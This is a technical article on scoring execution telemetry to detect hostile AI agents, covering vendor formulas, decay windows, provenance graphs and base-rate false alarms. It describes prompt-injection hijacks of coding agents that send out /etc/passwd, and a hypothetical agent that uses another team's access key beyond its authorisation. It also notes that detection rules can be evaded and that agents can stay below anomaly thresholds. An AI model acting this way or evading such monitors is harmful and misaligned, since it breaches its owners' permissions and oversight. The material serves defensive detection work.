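# Risk Scoring of Execution Activity to Detect Autonomous AI Attackers

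## What is being scored, and whom the score is meant to find

Risk scoring of execution activity is a computer security technique in which one program records what runs on a computer and another turns that record into a number that rises as the activity looks more like an attack. Analysts use the number to decide which machine, account or job to look at first. Security teams developed these scores to detect human intruders and ordinary malware. They now also want to use them to detect AI agents that carry out attacks, on networks whose owners often run their own AI agents.

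An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools in a loop. The model proposes a command. The harness, which is the software that supplies the model's tools, runs the command and returns the output, and the model then proposes the next command. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent, for the purpose of detection, as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its environment. Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines fit this definition.

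Suppose that someone or something runs these four commands on a Linux server within a few minutes:

```
cat /etc/passwd
curl -O "$SETUP_URL"
sudo cat /etc/shadow
ssh deploy@db02
```

The first command lists the accounts on the machine. The second downloads a file. The third prints the file where Linux keeps password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords), and the fourth logs in to another machine.

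Four different kinds of session can leave these same commands in the log. An administrator moving a service could type them to check which accounts exist, fetch the installer, see whether the service account has a password and log in to the new machine. A deployment script could run them every night. A coding agent might run them because a developer asked why the `deploy` account behaves differently on two servers. A hostile agent could use them to collect account names, bring in a tool, copy password hashes for cracking and spread to the database server.

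### What the telemetry records

Execution telemetry records what happens on a system: processes and their parents, command lines, file and credential access, logins and network connections. For each command above, it would typically include the program, its full command line, the account, the time, and the parent process, which might be a login shell, a job scheduler or an agent's harness.

Defenders collect this material from several sources. Endpoint sensors are security vendors' programs, installed on each machine, that send process, file and network events to a central server. They are usually part of an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product. The operating system also keeps audit logs. On Linux, a service called auditd can record each request a program makes to the kernel to start another program or open a file. Container platforms log the containers they start, and cloud providers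 log calls to their management interfaces and the account that made each call.

Sensors and logs miss some execution activity. Canale and Soulis point out that a sensor on a Windows host cannot observe an agent's processes inside a virtual machine, a container or the Windows Subsystem for Linux. *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, warns that default logging settings miss activity and that routers and older systems rarely offer detailed logs. It adds that some vendors charge extra for logs needed to detect certain intrusions.

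A detection rule adds to a score, raises an alert or blocks an action when telemetry meets a given condition. Many rules refer to ATT&CK, a public catalogue in which the US non-profit MITRE sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (their goals) and techniques (their ways of reaching them). The third command in the example has its own entry in ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), attackers combine `/etc/passwd` with `/etc/shadow`, which by default only the root user can read, and feed the result to password-cracking software.

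Splunk, which makes log-analysis software, gives a working rule on its *Detection* page for access to these files. The rule matches when a command line contains "passwd" or "shadow" and also contains `cat`, `nano`, `vim` or `vi`. A match adds a risk event worth 20 to the host but does not raise an alert by itself. The first and third commands in the example would match, whoever ran them. Splunk lists administrators as a known source of false positives and ships the rule switched off.

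Such a rule is easy to evade as well as easy to trigger. `less /etc/shadow` shows the same hashes without matching the rule, as does a Python program that opens the file directly. In an example CISA gives from real intrusions, attackers who copy a Windows network's password database with the built-in tool `ntdsutil` can shorten the argument "activate instance ntds" to "ac i ntds", which still works but doesn't match a rule that looks for the long form.

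MITRE's *Credential Access via /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow Parsing* (2025) takes a sturdier approach. It links the record of a program starting to the record of the file being opened and read, and looks for users who do not normally do this. Detection then depends less on which program is used, but there is more noise because ordinary software opens `/etc/passwd` constantly (even `ls -l` does, to turn user numbers into names). Each organisation therefore has to decide which programs, users and time windows count as unusual.

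None of the four commands needs malware. Attackers who use the tools already on a system are *living off the land*. According to CISA, this is effective because administrators use the same tools, which therefore carry valid signatures and a reputation for being safe. Service accounts and vulnerability scanners make detection harder because they regularly perform highly privileged actions that look suspicious. CISA's red teams, who attack networks with the owners' permission, frequently work this way, and defenders rarely notice them.

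Behavioural monitoring has had some success against living-off-the-land attacks because human operators fall into habits that defenders can learn. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a May report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expect agents to erode this advantage. An agent can vary its methods at each step, stay below the thresholds of anomaly detectors, and use the same interfaces as an organisation's own administrative agents. This is a forecast, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues concede that there is little data yet on what agents' operations look like on networks and endpoints. They also mention early research that did find detectable signatures.

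### What the telemetry leaves out

Money and configuration can partly solve the problem of missing log entries. Intent is harder to establish, because a log can show that a process read `/etc/shadow` but not why.

An agent at least produces text that bears on the question, since the model receives its instructions and returns its choices in words. Ordinary system monitoring does not capture those words, because they travel to and from the model's provider over an encrypted connection. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that captures them using eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel. The tool reads the prompts and replies where the encryption library handles them unencrypted, and also records the programs that start, the files they open and the connections they make. It then links an action to a model reply if the acting process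 descends from the agent, if the action follows the reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if a file name or command in the reply appears in the action. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

Their test case resembles the example above. They told a coding agent to download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The instruction made the agent read `/etc/passwd` and send it to an outside server, on the pretext that the build required it. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model concluded that the actions did not fit the stated goal. AgentSight slowed three ordinary development tasks by an average of 2.9%. The test shows that the missing context can be recovered, but it gives little evidence of how well a score would work with that context, because it covered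 one staged attack and Zheng and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for honest builds.

The method also needs the harness to run on a machine that the defender controls. An attacker can keep both model and harness elsewhere and send only commands. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender in this position, who receives network requests and, if the attacker manages to run commands on the target, a record of those commands. The defender cannot see the agent's messages, its tool calls or the model's internal state, and so must infer what is sending the commands from their effects.

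### Autonomous threat actors

In security writing, a threat actor is whoever is behind an attack. The most demanding definition of an autonomous threat actor comes from an earlier IAPS report, *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, March 2026). The report defines these agents, or HACCAs, as AI systems that can conduct entire multi-stage cyber campaigns without meaningful human direction, at the level of today's top criminal groups or state-affiliated actors. It treats their arrival as something still to be forecast.

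A defender cannot wait for that threshold. Huntress' *What Is an Agentic Threat Actor (ATA)?* defines the looser term "agentic threat actor" by method of operation, so an individual, a criminal business or a state can qualify if its AI system pursues a goal over several steps and adjusts as it goes. A still wider category, the hostile agent, is useful for scoring. It covers any AI agent doing harm on a system, whether an attacker directs it or it acts outside its authorisation. A hostile agent can come about in three ways, which leave different evidence.

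An attacker may direct the agent. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, for instance, Anthropic found that using an agent to orchestrate the attack was more distinctive than the number of techniques. Criminals have since used agents too. CyberInsider, citing Google's threat tracker for the third quarter of 2026, reports that one financially motivated actor used several agents to build and launch a large credential theft in less than six hours. If the agent runs on the attacker's own machine, the victim's telemetry begins with a login or an exploit from outside. If part of it runs on the victim's machine, the network log may show calls to a model provider, which are a good clue on a database server but a poor one on a developer's laptop.

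An attacker may instead take over an agent that is already there, usually by prompt injection. The attacker plants text in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction, as in the AgentSight test. Such takeovers have also happened outside the laboratory. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that in the s1ngularity attack of 2025, attackers used their targets' own agents to get data out. In a takeover, the organisation has already approved the program, the account and the model provider, so an allowlist of permitted agents would pass all three.

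There may also be no attacker at all. A coding agent told to repair a failed deployment could find another team's access key and use it to finish the job. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior When AI Agents Become Offensive Threat Actors* distinguishes this danger from hijacking. A hijacked agent is an "agentic attack vector", the route by which someone else gets in, but an agent can also become an "agentic threat actor" itself. This case is hard to score because there is no foreign login or malicious instruction to find. The evidence is the difference between what the agent did and what its owner allowed.

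### Is it an agent, and is it hostile?

A score meant to find hostile agents has to indicate both whether an agent is acting and whether the activity is hostile. Mittelsteadt and colleagues include these in a list of six questions that detection should eventually resolve. They leave the last two on the list to coordination between organisations, since monitoring inside one network cannot reveal parallel attacks on others. The table compares all six with what one network's telemetry can supply.

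| Question | What telemetry on one network can supply |
|---|---|
| Which activity is agentic, and which does a human direct? | Part of an answer, from timing, command patterns and connections to model services |
| Is the agent within its authorised boundaries? | The actions; the owner must have written the boundaries down |
| Is its behaviour malicious? | Part of an answer, from effects such as stolen credentials; not the intent |
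| What techniques does the attack use, and what models and components? | The techniques, often; the model and harness only by inference |
| Is this an isolated incident or part of a campaign? | Spread among the network's own machines, nothing beyond them |
| Who is responsible, and under whose authority does the agent act? | An account name for the owner's own agents; rarely anything on an outside attacker |

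Even detecting whether an agent is acting has a limit, which Canale and Soulis state formally. They describe what a detector can observe of a program $p$ as a pair, $x(p) = (\beta(p), \iota(p))$. The behaviour $\beta$ covers the shape of the process tree, the pattern of commands and the timing and volume of connections. The identity $\iota$ covers the names of the software, its publisher and the remote service it contacts. If an agent holds a connection to a model provider and runs shell commands, replacing the provider with a package index gives an ordinary automation script with the same $\beta$ but a different $\iota$, a "behavioural twin". A detector that uses only $\beta$ must give both programs the same verdict, so it either misses the agent or falsely flags the script.

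The proof is trivial, as they acknowledge, and how much it matters depends on how often agents and scripts look exactly alike in practice. Real agents and scripts may differ in finer features, such as the rhythm in which a model's reply streams in or the delay between the end of a reply and the next command. The proof does not rule out such differences. They propose also checking identity, meaning which service the process connects to. This works for an agent on the defender's machine, but if the agent sends its commands from outside, the victim's telemetry may contain no such connection.

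Even when a detector knows who or what ran the commands, it may be unable to tell whether the activity is hostile. Suppose the coding agent runs the four commands twice, once because the developer asked and once because a hidden instruction told it to. Behaviour and identity can be identical in both runs, but the authorisation differs, and that information is in a policy, a work ticket or the prompt. Canale and Soulis make the related point that unapproved agents in companies mostly do what their users asked, so the question is whether the tool has permission, which depends on identity and policy. Their detector therefore reports that an agent is present and leaves the judgement of harm to others.

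A score for hostility alone seems enough for deciding what to investigate, since an intruder who steals password hashes has to be stopped, whether human, script or model. Agent-likeness (how strongly activity resembles that of an AI agent, whatever its purpose) becomes useful afterwards, when the defender has to respond. An agent can work on many machines at once and change its approach when blocked. If it is the organisation's own coding assistant following someone else's instructions, the remedy is to stop the assistant and find the text that contained those instructions.

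Adding agent-likeness to the risk score would be a mistake, because it would raise the score of every coding assistant on the network, and coding agents already trigger detection rules written for human attackers. A defender who keeps the two values separate can require evidence of harm before raising an alarm and still know what kind of intruder to expect when one is raised.

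## How a risk score is computed from execution telemetry

A risk score combines many findings that are each too small to justify an alert, such as the 20 points that Splunk's password-file rule adds to a host. To compute one, a defender has to decide which entity receives the points, how many points each event adds, how fast old points fade and how high the total must be before an analyst sees it. Splunk calls its version risk-based alerting and publishes the formulas, default settings and search code, so a reader can follow most of the steps in a product that companies use.

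### Attaching events to an entity

The scored entity is usually a machine or a user account, but can also be a process tree, a job or an agent session. Outside the victim's network, it can be a customer account at a model provider, as in Anthropic's additive account score.

One person or machine often appears in the logs under several names, and the software has to merge these before adding up the points. Otherwise the points can be split between a username and an email address, leaving both totals below the threshold. Google Cloud's *Risk Analytics overview* ranks the names by reliability. For users, a Windows security identifier ranks above an email address, which ranks above a username. For machines, a hostname ranks above a network address, which can pass from one machine to another.

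Agents make it harder to choose which entity to score. A coding assistant normally runs under its developer's account, so a score for the account mixes the agent's actions with the developer's. A build server runs jobs for many teams, so a score for the host adds up unrelated events. Scoring each job separately avoids this, but an intruder who spreads four steps across four jobs then adds only one event to each job's score.

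Defenders can keep scores for several kinds of entity at once, but they then count the same event more than once. As a result, the same events can trigger one alert for a user and another for a machine. Splunk's *Threat Object Prevalence* computes a shared hash (a short fingerprint) of the events behind each alert, so defenders can suppress the second alert when its hash matches the first.

### Weighting each event

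Splunk's researchers score each detection rule out of 100 for impact, which is how serious the behaviour would be in an attack, and for confidence, which is how likely a match is to be genuine. They multiply the two scores and divide by 100 to get the rule's default weight. For a rule that detects downloads through PowerShell, a Windows command shell, they chose an impact of 80 and a confidence of 70, which gives a weight of 56. They base the impact and confidence scores on expert judgement rather than measured frequencies.

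The product can then adjust the weight for who or what is involved. Splunk uses this formula:

$$w = (\text{base} + \text{sum of additions}) \times \text{product of multipliers}$$

In Splunk's example, the base is 5, two conditions add 5 and 6, and two more each multiply by 2. The result is (5 + 5 + 6) × 2 × 2 = 64. Because the additions come before the multiplications, the added 6 contributes 24 points to the final weight.

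Splunk supplies seven such adjustments, all off by default. One multiplies the weight by 1.5 if the user is an administrator, and another does the same if the target machine is critical. With both enabled, an administrator who prints `/etc/shadow` on a critical server adds 20 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 45 points instead of 20. Adjustments can also lower a weight. For example, Splunk's guide suggests adding few or no points when a support technician runs network commands on a colleague's computer, but still recording the event in case it later forms part of a pattern.

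Multiplying a risk score by the asset's value makes sense if the score only decides what an analyst looks at first, because an attack on a critical server does more damage. But the result no longer measures how likely an attack is. In a worked example from Elastic's *Entity risk scoring*, a user's alerts produce a score of 36.16 out of 100. The user has the highest level of importance, which has a weight of 2, and this raises the score to 53.11 even though the alerts are the same.

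Those figures are consistent with doubling the odds. A score of 36.16 out of 100 corresponds to odds of 36.16 to 63.84, or about 0.57. Doubling the odds gives about 1.13, or a score of 53.11. Multiplying the odds in this way is how one would add evidence that the account was compromised. But an account's importance is only weak evidence of compromise, to the extent that attackers prefer important accounts, so the score of 53 should not be read as a 53% chance of an attack.

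### Adding rarity

A weight written into a rule is the same in every organisation, although the same command can be routine in one and almost unknown in another. A rarity term corrects for this by comparing the event with a baseline for similar entities, the peer group:

$$r = -\log_2 p(\text{event} \mid \text{peer group})$$

If one in eight web servers downloads a file with `curl` on a given day, a download has a rarity of 3. If one in 1,024 reads `/etc/shadow`, that event has a rarity of 10. Because rarity is a logarithm, the software can add rarities instead of multiplying probabilities. Two independent events with a probability of 1/8 each have a joint probability of 1/64 and a combined rarity of 3 + 3 = 6.

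An event that has never occurred in the peer group would have a probability of zero and an infinite rarity. A common solution is to add a small number to the counts. For example, if an event has not occurred in 500 observations, adding one to its count and two to the total gives a probability of 1/502 and a rarity of about 9. The peer group should consist of similar machines, because a database server's normal activity would look rare among laptops. A baseline can also be narrower than a peer group and cover a single job.

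Splunk's newest score, the Entity Risk Score, accounts for rarity with multipliers instead of a logarithm. Splunk scales each rule's contribution by the average of three multipliers. The first is higher if the rule rarely fires for this entity, the second if it rarely fires anywhere in the organisation, and the third if analysts have found most of its alerts to be true. The third is useful because a rule that rarely fires can still be wrong almost every time it does.

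Rarity alone is a poor indicator of an attack, because a server's yearly upgrade is rare but harmless, and an attacker who uses tools already on the system may run nothing rare.

### Adding up over time

Old events should count for less than new ones. One way to do this is exponential decay, in which the score loses half its value in every half-life $h$:

$$S(t) = S(t-1)\cdot 2^{-\Delta t/h} + w$$

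Here $S(t-1)$ is the score after the previous event, $\Delta t$ is the time since then, and $w$ is the weight of the new event, including any points for rarity. If a host has 80 points and the half-life is six hours, 20 points remain after twelve hours without another event. The software needs to store only the last score and its time.

Splunk's standard alerts instead use a fixed window, in which an event counts in full until it is too old and then not at all. This is easy to explain to an analyst but has odd effects when events leave the window. Splunk gives the example of an analyst who cancels a score of 180 with a manual entry of −180. If the original events leave the window first, the entity's score is −180 until the manual entry leaves too, and new suspicious events during that time would be hard to notice. Some products reduce a finding's weight in steps. *Risk Scoring Settings*,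 a small vendor's manual page, describes counting a finding in full for a day, at 70% until the third day, 40% until the fifth and 20% until the seventh.

The last step is to compare the total with a threshold. Splunk has two conditions switched on by default:

- The entity's points over the last 24 hours add up to more than 100.
- Events over the last 7 days cover at least three ATT&CK tactics and come from at least four detection rules.

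(The manual's text says that the number of tactics must exceed three, but the search code accepts three.)

Splunk's guide gives an example of five findings on one machine: traffic on an unusual port (10 points), possible contact with an attacker's server (25), a noisy network alert (15), a new program set to run at startup (30) and a new scheduled task (35). None would justify an investigation alone, but together they total 115 points and cover four tactics, so they meet both conditions within a day.

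According to the same guide, customers see 30% to 80% fewer alerts with this method, but a footnote marks the figure as a testimonial, so it is weak evidence. A drop in alert volume also does not show how many of the remaining alerts are true, because the precision possible at a given threshold depends heavily on the base rate.

### Fast and slow attacks

The half-life determines which attacks a score can detect. Suppose four events on one host have weights of 20, 30, 45 and 40, in that order, and the threshold is 100. These weights are invented but plausible for the four commands in the earlier server example.

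If all four happen within ten minutes, there is almost no time for decay and the score reaches about 135. If they happen one a day and the half-life is six hours, each day contains four half-lives and only a sixteenth of the old score survives it. After the fourth event the score is

$$40 + \frac{45}{16} + \frac{30}{256} + \frac{20}{4096} \approx 43$$

The score never exceeds 47 on any of the four days. If the half-life is seven days instead, about 91% of the score carries over each day, so it climbs from 20 to 48, 89 and finally 120.

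| Timing of the four events | Final score, 6-hour half-life | Final score, 7-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Within ten minutes | about 135 | about 135 |
| One a day | about 43 | about 120 |

The slow score catches both attacks, but it also accumulates points from harmless activity. A harmless job that adds 10 points every day eventually lifts the slow score to $10/(1-2^{-1/7})$, or about 106, at each run. The score then falls to about 96 before the next run, so it crosses the threshold once a day. The same job never lifts the fast score, which has a six-hour half-life, above 11. To avoid these false alarms, the defender has to set a higher threshold for the slow score or count only unusual events, and either change could make it miss a short burst. The slow score also takes about three days to fall from 135 to 100 after a burst, while the fast one takes less than three hours, so the fast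 score shows much sooner whether an attack has stopped.

A defender needs both a short and a long scoring window, with a separate threshold for each. This matters particularly for agents, which can run commands seconds apart or wait a day between them. The overview of Google's product recommends a short window for finding repeated password guessing and a long one for slow activity. According to Google Cloud's *Specify entity risk score in rules*, the product accepts windows of 24 hours or 7 days.

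If the four events came one a day, Splunk's two default conditions could still miss them. No 24-hour window would contain enough points. The tactics condition covers 7 days, but it needs four different rules to fire, and reading `/etc/passwd` and reading `/etc/shadow` both trigger the same password-file rule. Even if other rules matched the download and the remote login, only three would have fired. A separate rule for listing accounts would fix this.

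A short half-life is also of little use if the software rarely updates the score. Splunk recalculates its Entity Risk Score every 20 minutes by default, and Elastic updates its scores hourly. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 29 minutes between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine, with 27 seconds as the fastest case. A score updated every 20 minutes comes too late to stop the fastest intruders from spreading, though it helps with the investigation.

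### Why repeated events mislead the sum

Points chosen by judgement have no unit, so it is hard to say what a total of 100 means. Probability theory offers a more precise version. Let $H$ mean that the activity is hostile and $B$ that it is benign. If the events $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are independent once we know which of the two is true, then

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(B\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(e_i\mid H)}{P(e_i\mid B)}$$

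To compute the logarithm of the odds that the activity is hostile, we start with a term for the base rate and add the logarithm of each event's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the event is in hostile activity than in benign activity. With base-2 logarithms, an event that is eight times as common in hostile activity adds 3. An event that is more common in benign activity lowers the total, whereas ordinary risk scores rarely subtract anything for such events.

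The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is $\log P(e\mid H) - \log P(e\mid B)$. If the peer group is benign, the rarity term supplies $-\log P(e\mid B)$ but does not measure how often attackers do the same thing. A typing mistake and a theft of password hashes can be equally rare. Severity and confidence are rough substitutes for the missing term, $\log P(e\mid H)$, since few organisations have seen enough intrusions to estimate it from their own records.

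The independence assumption often fails, and badly so with agents. Suppose a sandbox blocks an agent's twenty attempts to read a credentials file, and a blocked attempt is three times as common in hostile sessions as in benign ones. If we treat the attempts as independent, the likelihood ratio is $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, and the agent looks certain to be hostile.

But twenty attempts at one blocked action are not independent evidence. An agent that has failed once is likely to try again whatever its purpose, perhaps because its harness retries automatically or because the model misread the error message. The correct calculation uses the probability of each attempt given the earlier ones. If the chance of another try is 95% for a hostile agent and 90% for a harmless one, each retry has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. The combined ratio for all twenty attempts is then about 8,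 not 3.5 billion. These probabilities are invented too, but the ratio stays small as long as both kinds of agent usually retry.

A change of method after a failure can be more informative. In the attack model that Boboila and colleagues use, an attacker whose credential stops working obtains an equivalent one, and an attacker whose route is blocked looks for another path or exploit. These steps produce new kinds of events, which a score should count separately. A legitimate agent may also try another route, so these events should add only modest weight to the score.

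The same problem affects scores made from points. *Operationalizing Entity Risk Scoring in Splunk Enterprise Security 8.3+*, a post by Splunk employee 7thdrxn, warns that a plain sum can keep growing because many recorded events are also signs of benign activity. A high total may then call for adjusting a rule instead of investigating the entity.

### Caps, deduplication and distinct tactics

Splunk's *Limit Risk Rule Score Stacking* describes two ways to stop repeated events from dominating the total. The simpler method caps what any one rule can contribute at three times its highest single score. The other counts each distinct message from a rule once, up to ten messages per rule.

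Google's formula reduces the weight of everything except the worst finding:

$$\text{score} = \text{highest finding} + 0.2 \times \text{sum of the others}$$

Customers can change the default of 0.2. Elastic sorts an entity's alerts from highest to lowest score and gives lower-ranked alerts less weight. In its example, alert scores of 70, 45, 21, 21 and 21 combine to 36.16. This result fits a formula that divides the score in place $i$ by $i^{1.5}$, sums the results and divides the total by 2.612. Under that formula, the combined score cannot exceed the highest alert score, however many alerts there are.

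The table applies these methods to two cases. In the first, an agent repeats a blocked action twenty times at 10 points each. The second is the earlier set of four events, each from a different rule, within ten minutes.

| Method | Twenty retries | Four different events |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 200 | 135 |
| Cap at three times the rule's highest score | 30 | 135 |
| Each distinct message once | 10 | 135 |
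| Highest plus 0.2 of the rest (Google) | 48 | 63 |
| Falling weights (formula fitted to Elastic's example) | about 8 | about 26 |
| Number of distinct tactics | 1 | up to 4 |

The scales differ between rows, so the useful comparison is across the two columns within each row. Only the plain sum ranks the retries above the four different events.

Each remedy has a weakness. If an agent tries a different file name each time and the rule includes the name in its message, twenty attempts produce twenty distinct messages. Deduplication counts ten of them, the maximum per rule, for 100 points, while the cap would still allow only 30. Google's formula reduces noise but sets no limit. *Adoption Guide* (Ninichuck, 2026), written by Google staff, gives the example of a user with one credential-theft finding of 90 and 25 alerts of 30 each. The score is 90 + 0.2 × 750 = 240, so the minor alerts still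 contribute more than the serious one.

Sometimes the repetition is itself the attack, as when someone guesses thousands of passwords. A cap would hide this. A rule that measures the volume and adds points once when the volume is unusual works better.

Repetition distorts a count of distinct tactics less easily, because twenty retries still belong to one tactic. However, the count depends on the labels that rule writers attach, and one rule can have several. Splunk requires four different rules, so a single rule with three labels cannot raise an alert. Many administrative tasks also cover several tactics, as in the earlier example of moving a service.

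Splunk's Entity Risk Score, which ranges from 0 to 100, is a weighted average of five values: the sum of all finding scores, the highest single score, the number of findings that score at least 50, the total number of findings, and the sum of each rule's highest score. Repeated findings from the same rule still raise the sum of all scores and the counts, but they affect the result less than they would in a plain sum.

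### Scoring chains of events

None of these methods checks whether the events are related. On a busy server, for example, the host's score would add together a backup job reading `/etc/shadow`, a developer downloading a package, and a monitoring tool logging in to another machine.

Sequence scoring uses the order of events. A model learns which event usually follows which, and the score rises when an unexpected event comes next. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives as examples DeepLog and LogBERT, which apply neural networks to sequences of log entries. Neither system explicitly represents which events caused which, which is a problem on a server where entries from unrelated processes are mixed together in the log.

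A provenance graph records those causal links. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are events such as "process A started process B" or "process B wrote file C". Suppose a shell starts `curl`, `curl` writes a script, the shell runs the script, and the script reads `/etc/shadow` and opens a connection to another machine. The graph connects these events in one chain that doesn't include the backup job or the monitoring tool.

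The software can then score the chain. Each step may be common by itself, since people download scripts and backup programs read `/etc/shadow`, but it is unusual for a newly downloaded script to read that file. Adding up the rarity of each step gives longer chains higher scores, so the total also needs a correction for length.

*NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) is an early system of this kind for sorting alerts. It takes an alert raised by another product and builds a graph of the events that led to it or followed from it. It scores those events by how unusual they are in the organisation's history, then spreads the scores along the edges of the graph, so that an event's neighbours affect how suspicious it looks. The alert's total score comes from the most anomalous connected part of the graph.

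In a test on 364 alerts, *NoDoze* reduced false alarms by 86% and saved analysts more than 90 hours. For true alerts, its graphs were about a hundredth the size of those from earlier tools. This is good evidence that context helps to sort alerts, but it comes from only one organisation, which had 200 computers according to Mercer (2019) in *Hassan's NoDoze Brings Triage to Security*. NoDoze also cannot find an attack that triggered no alert.

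Building graphs is also slow. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) notes that provenance methods can take more than a minute per alert. Mercer cites an average of 17,000 alerts a week at large organisations. At one minute each, these would take 283 hours to process, more than the 168 hours in a week, so the work has to run on several machines or cover only some of the alerts.

HOLMES, also from 2019, looks for attacks directly by correlating suspicious flows of information, such as data that passes from an outside address through a process into a file. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later comparison in which HOLMES found between 74% and 98% of the malicious nodes in data from DARPA-E3, a simulated-attack exercise run by the US defence research agency, but only 23% in data from industry. It did worse on the industry data mainly because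 it traces attacks from untrusted outside addresses, and some of the malicious processes never contacted one directly. HOLMES could miss a hijacked coding assistant for the same reason if the planted text reached the assistant through a site that the defender trusts.

Later systems replaced many hand-written rules with models of normal behaviour. KAIROS, for example, uses a neural network to give each event an anomaly score. According to *PROVEX* (2025), KAIROS adds up these scores in 15-minute windows and links suspicious windows that involve the same processes or files. It raises an alert if the combined score of the linked windows exceeds a threshold. In one DARPA-E3 attack, it joined five windows into a single incident of about 75 minutes.

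More detailed alerts tend to be less accurate. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) points out that an alert on a whole graph does not show the analyst which part is wrong, while alerts on single nodes or edges produce many false positives. Its system searches for the smallest set of events whose removal would make the detector classify the graph as benign, which gives the analyst a short list to check. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) instead combines seven detectors. It converts their scores into percentiles, so that one detector's scale cannot dominate, and has the detectors vote on each entity. In one attack, five of the seven flagged a compromised Firefox process on an Android device, and the record of votes showed the analyst which five.

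Sun and colleagues built SHIELD to improve both precision and detail. A small neural network first finds time windows that probably contain an attack. SHIELD then picks out the most suspicious events and adds the events connected to them. A language model compares these events with a profile of normal activity and explains which ones belong to the attack. SHIELD reads logs as text without building a complete graph, but it still uses the links between processes and files.

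On DARPA-E3, SHIELD had a precision of 98%, against 32% for the best of three graph-based systems and less than 1% for the other two. Its precision was 96% on a second dataset, against 45% for an older text-based system, and 69% on a third, against 9% for a graph-based system. Sun and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and roughly three in ten of SHIELD's detections on the third dataset were false. The language models' training data may also have included descriptions of these public attacks. Sun and colleagues observe that training data often contain indicators from known campaigns, and in their preliminary tests, models missed an attack tool after the attacker had renamed it.

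Chains are also hard to separate when many of them pass through one process. Sun and colleagues describe this problem, *dependency explosion*, in long-running processes with many connections. An AI agent's harness is likely to be such a process. It may read hundreds of files and start hundreds of commands in a session, and every command might depend on every file read before it, since the model can use anything it has read. A graph that includes all these possible links would connect harmless debugging in the morning to credential theft in the afternoon. Linking each command to the model reply that requested it, as AgentSight does, would split the session into smaller pieces, but only on machines where the defender can capture the agent's messages.

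## What base rates imply for false alarms

A score triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold. If intrusions are rare enough, most alarms are false even when the detector seldom makes mistakes, because harmless events are so numerous that the small share it flags outnumbers the intrusions it catches. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces the fallacy with a medical test. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick and the test finds 99 of them, but it also wrongly reports the disease in 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

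The same calculation works for alarms. If $A$ is an alarm, $H$ hostile activity and $B$ benign activity, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H\mid A)=\frac{P(H)\,P(A\mid H)}{P(H)\,P(A\mid H)+P(B)\,P(A\mid B)}$$

The left side is the precision, which is the share of alarms that are true. $P(H)$ is the base rate, $P(A\mid H)$ is the detection rate, and $P(A\mid B)$ is the false-positive rate.

Axelsson imagines a site with a few dozen Unix machines that write a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one benign record in 100,000, its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 66%. If it catches 70% of intrusions, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Several systems whose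 published results Axelsson compared had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his target of one in 100,000.

Two intrusions a day is a high rate. A company might instead run 100,000 automated jobs a day and have one hostile session every 100 days, a base rate of one in ten million. If its detector catches 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign ones, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms over 100 days and, on average, 0.99 true ones. For an alarm to have even odds of being true, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in ten million.

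With this base rate, the log-odds form of the risk score starts at about −23.3 (in base-2 logarithms). An alarm from this detector is 990 times as likely in a hostile session as in a benign one, so it adds about 10. Other evidence has to add the remaining 13.3 to reach even odds.

The company's base rate is an assumption, and real figures are hard to get. Sophos (2026), a security vendor, notes that AI assistance leaves no visible trace in the telemetry of many incidents, so it is probably more common than any vendor can prove. But the conclusion does not depend on an exact figure, because even if hostile sessions were ten times as common, there would still be about 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

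*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected when they ran it on live data from many clients. They traced this to the base rate. They preferred to have analysts sift through the extra alarms rather than risk missing attacks. That choice is reasonable when there are ten false alarms for each true one, but it would be hard to justify if there were 10,000.

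### What counts as one case

The company's 100,000 daily runs may come from only 500 job templates, each running 200 times a day on average. This changes how much work the false alarms cause.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% means 100 false alarms a day. Many of them may come from the same template, because a template that reads a password file today will probably read it again tomorrow. All 100 could even come from one backup job that runs 100 times a day and trips the same rule every time, in which case an analyst could remove them all by checking the job once and correcting the rule. If the errors were independent, they would be scattered over all the templates, and correcting one template would remove only one alarm every five days on average.

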